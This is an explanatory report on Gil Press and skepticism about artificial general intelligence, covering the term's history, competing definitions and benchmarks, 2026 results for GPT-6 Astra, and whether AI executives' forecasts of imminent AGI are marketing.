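# Gil Press's skepticism about artificial general intelligence

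## Who is Gil Press, and where did the idea of AGI come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, though definitions differ on which tasks and how well. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies aim to build it. Skeptics reply that nobody has defined AGI well enough to aim at it, and that announcements that it is near are largely marketing. Gil Press, a Forbes columnist on the history of computing, brings to this dispute his habit of looking up who first used a fashionable technology term and for what purpose.

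AGI is distinct from two related terms, human-level AI and narrow AI. Human-level AI is AI that matches people, though those who use the phrase often don't specify which people, at which tasks or by what standard. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow AI because it only played chess.

### Press's career and columns

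Press spent much of his career in the technology industry, which he now writes about. His Foreign Policy contributor page, *Gil Press*, lists senior posts in marketing and research management at NORC (a social science research center at the University of Chicago), the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and the data storage company EMC. *All posts by Gil Press* gives his later business as gPress, a consultancy in social science and market research. He has also kept several blogs, and he introduces himself in the *Author Archives* of one of them with the line "I launched the Big Data conversation."

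Many of the Forbes columns connect anniversaries that fall in the same week. Infostory's *From Social Security to Social Anxiety*, which Press republished on his own blog, links the first monthly Social Security check (January 31, 1940, for $22.54) to the launch of Facebook (February 4, 2004). Another column, which MIT News summarized, marks the day in 1951 when the Whirlwind computer came online. A third compares Steve Jobs of Apple and Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM as salesmen of smart machines.

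Press has written histories of individual terms that date their early uses. Press (2012), in *A Very Short History of Data Science*, notes that "data science" first appeared in a conference title in 1996, and includes a 2011 article on whether the field is "just a faddish rebranding of statistics". That article's title calls the term "flawed but useful", a description that could also fit AGI. insideHPC's *A Brief History of Big Data* (2013) quotes Press's finding that the first article in the ACM digital library to use the phrase "big data" dates from October 1997. In that article, Michael Cox and David Ellsworth were concerned with data sets too large for a computer's memory or disk. Press's *How Data Became Big*, in Ubiquity, traces concern about the volume of data back further, to the 1941 phrase "information explosion".

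He has treated AI the same way. One column on Infostory starts with Herman Hollerith's 1889 patent on a punched-card tabulating machine, which Press treats as the beginning of a marriage between statistics and computer engineering that people have since renamed "machine learning", then "deep learning", then, popularly, "artificial intelligence". He calls the 1890 US census, for which Hollerith's machines counted 62,622,250 people, the first large-scale machine learning project. That goes too far, because a tabulator adds up holes in cards but does not learn, meaning it does not change its behavior based on what it has counted. Press is right that there is a continuity of purpose, but we can infer little from it about what the machines can do. Any history of AGI told through its labels has the same limitation.

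Press also distrusts the opposite style of history. In a Forbes column, he complains about stories of endless revolutions that "change everything" and calls them "history as hype". Lifeboat Foundation's *When Artificial Intelligence Started To ‘Change The World’* (2016) reproduces part of the column.

In the most revealing of the columns, Press examines a forecast of his own. At DEC in 1989 he wrote a report called "Computing in the 1990s", which predicted distributed networks of data centers, servers and desktop machines. The forecast was good, but neither that report nor his others from the period mentioned the internet, even though he had used it himself to answer readers' questions. DEC owned the largest private network in the world, and Press, as he tells it on Infostory, could only picture a future that looked like that network. He finds the same fault in forecasts from IBM and AT&T,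 which described "what they wanted the future to be". A skeptic can make the same criticism of companies that sell AI and predict AGI. But Press also grants that most of what IBM and AT&T predicted did roughly come true, though not in the way they expected.

This account of Press draws on the Infostory columns, the two histories of terms and extracts from other Forbes pieces. His column on AGI, which Cliffipedia's *Ben Goertzel* lists as *Artificial General Intelligence Or AGI: A Very Short History*, was not available, so this report gives the arguments against AGI as skeptics generally make them.

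### From Turing to narrow AI

The idea of AGI is about half a century older than the name. Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that settling the meaning of "machine" and "think" by common usage would reduce the question to something like a Gallup poll, so he replaced it with a game. The historian Thomas Haigh, who co-wrote a book on the early computer ENIAC that Press praised in the "history as hype" column, describes the rules in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM. A judge converses over two teleprinter links, one to a person and the other to a machine. The machine passes if judges are no better at telling it from the person than they are at telling a man who pretends to be a woman from an actual woman. The game provides an operational definition, which specifies the test and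 the score by which to judge a claim.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" came five years later, in a request for funding. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, approached the Rockefeller Foundation in early 1955 about a summer seminar. According to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, the foundation's Robert Morison was unsure that it would fund such a visionary project. At the end of August, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They based the plan on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and all the other features of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them.

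The conjecture is that every feature of intelligence can be described exactly, and that such a description is enough for a machine to work from. The second claim was fairly safe by 1955, since a digital computer can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out for it, given enough time and memory. The first was far less certain, but McCarthy and colleagues assumed that exact descriptions could be found with enough work. They wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than any lack of machine capacity. They listed language, "neuron nets", self-improvement, abstraction and creativity among the problems, and expected a significant advance on at least one of them in a single summer.

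The Dartmouth proposal set out a research program but did not specify how much of intelligence a machine must simulate, or how anyone would check. Turing had supplied a test, but no research program. In his 2018 essay *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the proposal neither explains what human intelligence is nor defines the new term, and that other researchers took up the phrase within months anyway.

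Researchers then turned to narrower problems. In a 1948 paper, Turing had suggested starting with games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, because the sensors and motors of the day were poor. Researchers largely followed this advice. They wrote programs for chess and theorem proving, and spent decades on "blocks world", a simulated tabletop of simple shapes where a program could plan, see or follow instructions without handling the complexity of a real room. According to Brooks, they chose blocks world because their tools allowed progress there on problems they thought would matter for human-level intelligence. Then the subfields grew their own journals and conferences, until no one could keep up with the whole field.

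Brooks holds that general intelligence "has always been the goal", while the column in Communications of the ACM reports that talk of human-like machines vanished from the textbooks after early predictions proved embarrassing. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook gave the field's purposes as making computers more useful and understanding the principles behind intelligence. Elaine Rich's, six years later, chose a definition that avoided the philosophical questions. Both accounts can be true if researchers kept the ambition but stopped admitting to it, as Ben Goertzel says many did. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that at the first workshop on AGI, which he organized in 2006, he found "a lot of AI researchers" with such ambitions who kept quiet to protect their reputations.

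General-purpose systems began to look possible through a method that the Dartmouth conjecture had not anticipated. People wrote the rules for twentieth-century AI, but a neural network now learns from large amounts of data, and nobody first has to describe the feature of intelligence it ends up imitating. Press found the same pattern in the IBM and AT&T forecasts.

### How AGI got its name

The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper he presented at a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and artificial general intelligence would upset the world's military balance far more than Pentagon planners imagined. If machines can copy themselves and need no human workers, a country's arsenal can double repeatedly within hours. A rival that starts one doubling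 late then faces about twice its own force, so each side has reason to start first. AGI matters to this argument because it would replace human factory workers. Gubrud was calling for arms control and had no system to sell or field to promote.

The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper, which Goertzel, who made the term known, learned of only years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a 2011 blog post, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He judged the title too controversial, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but accepted it as the best suggestion. "Strong AI", the term that the inventor Ray Kurzweil favored, implied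 that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already attached it to a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel (2007) also disliked "human level intelligence", a phrase that workshops at mainstream AI conferences had begun to use.

Goertzel told Muehlhauser that one of his main goals was to make it easier to attract money and volunteer collaborators to his own projects. Bruce Klein, his partner in organizing the 2006 workshop, had tried and failed to raise funds from investors, and concluded that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. Promotion was therefore part of the effort from the start, but it was unusual because the two men paid for the workshop out of their own limited funds, and the subject could then damage a researcher's standing.

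An annual AGI conference began in 2008. Goertzel deliberately opened it to anyone who shared the goal, whatever their approach. Ten years later, Brooks looked at the same openness and saw groups with "very little commonality of approach or measures of progress". He counted 47 papers in a decade of the field's journal, none of them about a working system that was intelligent in any meaningful way, and warned reporters that the catchy name had fooled them into thinking there was a new push toward an old goal. He was right about the journal, but by 2018 the engineering was happening in companies.

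Legg went on to cofound DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the term's changing meanings, he is its Chief AGI Scientist. OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, referred to "human-level AI". In its later mission statement, OpenAI promises to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which changed the standard from mental ability to paid work. The jasmi.news essay reports that all the leading laboratories have informally named AGI as their goal, although Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, finds the word too religious and prefers "powerful AI".

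The reasons for choosing the name "artificial general intelligence" are not evidence about AGI itself, though a skeptic as interested in history as Press could use them to support his case. An editor chose the name from a handful of suggestions, partly to attract money, and building AGI is now the stated purpose of some of the most heavily funded companies in the world. But the term "artificial intelligence" also came from a funding request. The idea behind AGI had been in print for decades before the editor needed a book title, and Gubrud's use of the term, the first on record, was a warning.

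The history does support a more limited complaint, that the term was vague from the start. The blog New Savanna argues that AGI was always "an aspirational term, not a technical one", because it didn't refer to any particular mechanism or technology. Goertzel would probably agree. In the 2011 post he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg had by then helped to collect more than seventy definitions of it. Goertzel kept the name because he thought some systems are still more general than others, and he had offered a formal measure of that generality at the 2010 conference. The early vagueness does no lasting harm if that measure or one like it works, but if none does, the problem is the goal itself, which a better name would not have fixed.

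## Is "human-level intelligence" too ill-defined to be a goal?

Skeptics object that "human-level" can't serve as a target because the phrase doesn't specify a person or a task. Each person is better at some things than others, and a good accountant may get lost in her own city. A machine can therefore match one person and fall short of another, or beat everybody at arithmetic and still fail to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Anyone who claims that a machine has reached the human level has to choose the people and tasks first. Someone else can choose differently, so no result can settle whether researchers have reached the goal.

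The objection would be weaker if all these abilities came from a single underlying one, and some psychologists think they do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman called this correlation the g-factor, with g for "general intelligence". Other researchers dispute what the correlation means. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan calls IQ tests snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because what helps one ability can hurt another. For example, young children's minds are still changing, which makes them learn quickly but plan badly.

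Even if g is real, it describes how abilities correlate in people, and they may not correlate in a machine. Examiners can use a vocabulary test on a child because children who know many words have usually learned much else too. Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a language model's designers decide its vocabulary, so the same test is useless for a model.

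All this supports the claim that the concept is vague, but whether it is a bad goal is a separate question. Doctors aim at health even though medicine has never had an exact definition of it. A precise definition can also make a poor goal for science. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI will have achieved AGI once its systems can generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are right that this is much better defined than the wording in OpenAI's charter. An auditor could apply it, but a company could meet it with a scientifically uninteresting product that sells well.

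### The definitions compared

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. A system that did most paid work better than people but could not remember the previous day would meet only OpenAI's definition. A system with every human mental ability, each at the level of an ordinary adult, would meet only Hassabis's, since an ordinary adult can't outperform the professionals in most jobs. Neither definition includes a list of tasks or a passing score, so neither is operational.

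In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance against people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the grades. An "Emerging" system roughly matches an unskilled person, a "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the grid that lists Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso. It rates the best language models of the time as Competent at a few narrow tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, though nobody had yet built a Competent general system.

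The percentiles specify reasonably well which people a system is compared with. But as Scientific American notes, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to measure human skill at them. Morris calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, filled in the tasks. They count a system as AGI if the range and level of its mental abilities at least equal those of "a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on how scores on different mental tests go together. Ten abilities carry ten points each:

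- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A system earns points by solving tasks adapted from human test batteries, and 100 points means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 points for reasoning, and none for storing new long-term memories.

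*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI against fixed criteria, rates this one highly for naming its reference group but faults it for not stating whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the abilities equally to favor breadth. A model with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage would therefore score 90, which sounds nearly complete, even though it couldn't remember anything from the previous week. Roitblat's complaint about giving human tests to machines also applies. Hendrycks and colleagues can partly answer it because they specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can write new questions that no model has memorized. They also acknowledge that the score measures neither job skills nor how much work AI will automate.

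All these definitions use people, or people's work, as the yardstick. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without one. Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter went through definitions of intelligence by psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

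The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K), so simple environments count far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favor agents that apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen.

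If, say, the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's total, which is practically nothing, while a single environment with a 10-bit program could add as much as 1/1,024. Deep Blue only plays chess, so it does badly in almost all the simple environments. Legg and Hutter conclude that it ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded and usually repeats the best one.

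The formula doesn't mention humans, so nobody has to decide which human to use. Legg and Hutter allow that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses. But nobody can compute the score, because E is infinite and no general method can find K. To show that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter program. That requires knowing whether each would ever finish running, and Turing proved that no procedure can decide this in every case. K is also partly arbitrary, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and a different choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents.

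Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They think it is better to define the concept cleanly and then approximate it, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) later attempted. This is a good reply to the charge that "general intelligence" means nothing when applied to machines. It doesn't make "human-level" well defined, because their measure doesn't specify a human score and nobody knows what that score would be.

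### GPT-6 Astra: one model, several verdicts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, some technology executives said that AGI had arrived. Whether they were right depends on the definition of AGI, as two of the model's test results show.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has a few possible actions but no instructions, and must work out each game's aim and how to achieve it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. To measure efficiency, the foundation divides the human baseline's moves by the AI's moves for each level the AI completes and squares the result, so an AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels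 count more. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%.

"Human-level" has a quite specific definition here. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level comes from roughly the median player among those who completed it. On a game that only two people finished, most of the public would fail to reach the "human" level.

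ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. An AI would get the same score if it completed every level but used about 26% more moves than the baseline on each. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves, while the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests.

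*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the gap to the harness. There is good reason to be wary of harnesses, because in the foundation's early trials a hand-built one raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. But an average of 99.9% rules out even one failed game, and the adapter lets the model keep its train of thought between moves, as human players do, without giving it a strategy. On balance the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, though the phrase "human-level" doesn't specify which equipment to allow.

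Astra did much worse on paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 21% for Astra and 41.3% for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2. This test compares AI with specialists who do the job for a living, a higher bar than members of the public who have never seen the game.

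So someone who equates AGI with learning new skills efficiently can cite the 99.9% and say that Astra at least comes close. By the standard in OpenAI's charter, one freelance project in five is far from "most" valuable work, even allowing that the index covers only remote work. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, adds that OpenAI reported no result on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, would say that AGI arrived years before Astra. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that this view treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Goertzel tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

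AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives the most thorough comparison of Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The society, which has its own AGI conference and journal, concedes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Astra's scores range from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society had evidence on Turing's imitation game only from earlier GPT models. It also declines to credit Astra with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, because a stronger internal model produced the proof, and abilities spread across several systems don't make any one of them general. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI.

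These results don't contradict each other. Someone who knew all of them would have a good picture of what Astra can do, and would learn nothing more from hearing whether it is AGI.

### Is AGI a bad goal?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think that the term does harm. They describe six "traps", several of which come from vagueness. Researchers who use the same word assume that they have the same goal, and experimenters who never specify what would count as failure can interpret almost any result as success. "General" alone has at least eight meanings in the literature, from the variety of tasks a system can handle to its performance on unfamiliar data, and researchers who put off choosing between them create problems for later. Even a perfect definition would not remove the other traps. Money or luck can lead researchers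 to adopt a goal that has little merit, and the people affected have little say in the choice. The paper recommends replacing the single general goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider group of people.

The authors grant that better definitions, such as the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, help. But they argue that a single unifying goal still works against having many, and that "intelligence" and "generality" carry too much cultural weight for any careful definition to contain the hype. Their point about hype is plausible, but the one about crowding out other goals is less so, since a general system can serve many specific goals at once. For example, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.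 These results don't address the complaint about who gets to choose the goals.

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that skeptics who complain about definitions are missing the point, because if AGI were as momentous as people suppose, it should be obvious when someone had built it. The Manhattan Project had a true milestone, because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and the bomb changed world politics at once. A company's announcement of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses and governments nothing to act on, because economic effects depend on further inventions and on how quickly organizations change. People care about AGI because of its expected effects but have to define it by the system's properties, and the effects depend heavily on how people deploy the system. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could identify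 AGI only in retrospect.

This argument works well against treating AGI as a single threshold, but less well against thresholds in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) agrees that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI, and proposes that governments watch for three specific capabilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system with one of these could be a national security concern even if it can't do everyday physical tasks such as folding clothes.

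Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that researchers can know which direction to work in without defining exactly what would count as success. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that people took up the term to pull the field back toward its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" for everyone else's research, some of which later helped to advance machine intelligence. Still, people have set precise goals in pursuit of the vague one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI a moving target, has written new tests as models improved on the old ones.

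A research program can continue indefinitely with an ill-defined goal, because nobody has to certify that it is finished. Lawmakers and companies have a harder time when they write AGI into a statute or a contract. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, says that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a sum of money to define AGI in their agreement.

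## Are declarations of imminent AGI marketing?

If nobody can certify that AGI has arrived, nobody can show that a company announced it too soon, so skeptics look at who makes the announcements. They say that the heads and founders of the companies building the most capable AI models forecast AGI because the forecasts bring in money. They add that experts have made similar forecasts since the 1950s and been wrong. The second complaint weakens the first, because the most famous failed forecasts came from professors with no product to sell.

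### The early predictions

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Skeptics usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 at the latest. Marvin Minsky, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That deadline is loose, but it had surely passed by 2000.

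Others pushed back their dates. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that by about 1978 machines would be designing better machines and setting off an explosion of progress. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how bad this record is. He doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain or face-to-face service. This seems too generous. Comparative advantage explains why an employer might still hire people even if machines could do everything, but Simon's claim about what machines could do was still wrong.

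Muehlhauser has a stronger case about a line from a 1970 *Life* article, in which Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Skeptics should stop using the line, because Minsky denied saying it and other researchers complained of invented quotations. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Simon's optimism wasn't typical either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, expected it to take more than 50 years, or until after 2022. Most early papers on AI included no forecast. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, narrow programs that imitated specialists' decisions. Muehlhauser knows of only three published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992,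 so researchers did not promise AGI in every decade after Dartmouth.

Some of the early optimists were honestly mistaken. They believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that mastered it would have mastered thinking in general. But professors also had grants to win. Patrick Winston, the textbook author, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, AI researchers "found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The early record supports both honest error and the pursuit of funding as explanations, and nobody can say how much of the optimism came from each.

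### Press on salesmen

Press has written with some warmth about the selling of smart machines. *How Steve Jobs and Thomas Watson Sr. Sold AI to the Public* (Press, 2018) describes IBM's launch of the SSEC computer in January 1948, when the public knew such machines as "giant brains". Watson, IBM's chief executive, had his engineers take the finished machine apart and rebuild it in the lobby of the company's Madison Avenue headquarters, where crowds on the sidewalk could watch the lights flash. He also wanted the lobby's black columns removed, but they supported the building, so IBM retouched them out of the brochure photograph.

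The photograph misrepresented the lobby, but the computer was real. Press quotes the historian Brian Randell, who judged it almost certainly the first working machine that could both execute its stored instructions and do arithmetic on them. Press admires the Macintosh just as much. He quotes Steve Jobs's boast that "every bone in my body says it's going to be great" and recalls from experience in his own office that nothing else at the time was like it.

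So by Press's own account, a showman can have a worthwhile product. But at these launches Watson and Jobs were selling machines that people could see, while someone who forecasts AGI is selling one that doesn't exist yet.

Press is harder on Google DeepMind. *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (Press, 2018) compares two moments when journalists thought they saw a human mind at work in a machine: the second game of Deep Blue's 1997 match, and a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Press attributes both to brute force. One of IBM's programmers had said Deep Blue was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". Press complains that Google's programmers, by contrast, let people think they were building machines in the human image, and often encouraged the belief.

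"Brute force" is a fair description of Deep Blue, which examined 200 million moves a second, but it is less fair to AlphaGo, which had learned from millions of positions which moves were worth examining. Press exempted only the computer scientist Peter Norvig from his complaint that Google promoted human-like machines. But in 2023, as Musser notes, Norvig and Agüera y Arcas published an essay declaring that AGI had already arrived, which was a bolder claim than most lab leaders had made.

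Neither column mentions AGI, and both are older than the statements that skeptics now complain about.

### What the lab leaders said

AGI is a documented part of AI companies' pitch. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) opens with a 2019 event at which a journalist asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, how the company planned to make money. Altman answered that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how. AI Now Institute also describes AGI's promised effects on society as central to the companies' sales pitch to investors.

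When OpenAI was founded in 2015, Altman named 2025 as the year it would build AGI, but he later called that choice "totally random", according to *Be Wary of Sam Altman’s AI Doublespeak* (2025), a column reposted on QOSHE.

Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected several of the many forecasts of imminent AGI made in early 2025. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver it during Trump's new term. Hassabis thought AGI was "probably a handful of years away". Amodei was "relatively confident" that within two or three years models would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Axios called "a few years" a convenient timeline because it is soon enough to tempt people but far enough away for them to forget the promise before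 the date arrives.

Hassabis's statements fit that description fairly well. In May 2023 he said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). In May 2026 he said at a Google conference that AGI was "just a few years away". PCMag found this strange coming from a Nobel laureate whose company had a reputation for real breakthroughs.

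Altman's statements are harder to explain as simple hype. In January 2025, the same month as his confident blog post, he responded to rumors on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI by telling people to lower their expectations, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). By August he was saying that "AGI" wasn't a useful term, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Someone who only wanted attention would have let the rumors spread. But his caution is also consistent with marketing, since a good salesman avoids promising something that customers will expect very soon.

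OpenAI returned to the term AGI in 2026. In April it said it was 70% to 80% of the way there. *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) contrasts that figure with a cognitive scientist's view that AGI was nowhere close. Nobody can check such a percentage without an agreed threshold for AGI. Five months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) adds that Brockman left it to users to decide whether the model qualified. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company made no official claim to have reached AGI.

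Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, declaring that "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more on the way. The declaration was his second of the year, so TechSpot titled its article *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

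### The Microsoft clause

For several years, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have reduced the legal rights of Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built it. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration.

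That constraint no longer applied by the time of the Astra launch. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term and that using it as one has no downside.

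Siegler is right about the downside. Under the old contract, a false declaration could have landed OpenAI in court. In September 2026 Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without contractual risk, and he had already conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". His remark is good evidence of what he believes, or wants others to believe, but poor evidence about Astra. However, OpenAI never used the old clause to declare AGI when it stood to gain from doing so, which counts slightly against the view that the company will say whatever is profitable.

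### How much a motive counts

A listener should ask how much more likely the speaker is to say "AGI is near" if it's true than if it's false. For example, a listener might start out 20% confident that AGI is less than five years away (all the numbers here are made up). An independent researcher might say AGI is near 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were not. The statement is four times as likely if true, which moves the listener's odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. A chief executive who is raising money might say it 95% of the time if it were true and 85% if it were not. This makes the statement only about 1.1 times as likely if true, so the listener should move from 20% to about 22%.

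A strong motive can therefore make a forecast nearly worthless as evidence, but it can't by itself lower the listener's estimate below 20%. A skeptic who wants to show that AGI is far away needs other evidence, such as tasks that the systems fail at.

Some critics go further and accuse executives of lying. The Bloomberg Government opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* raises the possibility of securities fraud when chief executives sell investors a vision "they know is out of reach". That accusation depends on whether they do know it, which a profit motive doesn't prove. An op-ed in the Taipei Times (2025) is more careful, and allows that the forecasters may believe what they say even though it is partly hype aimed at investors.

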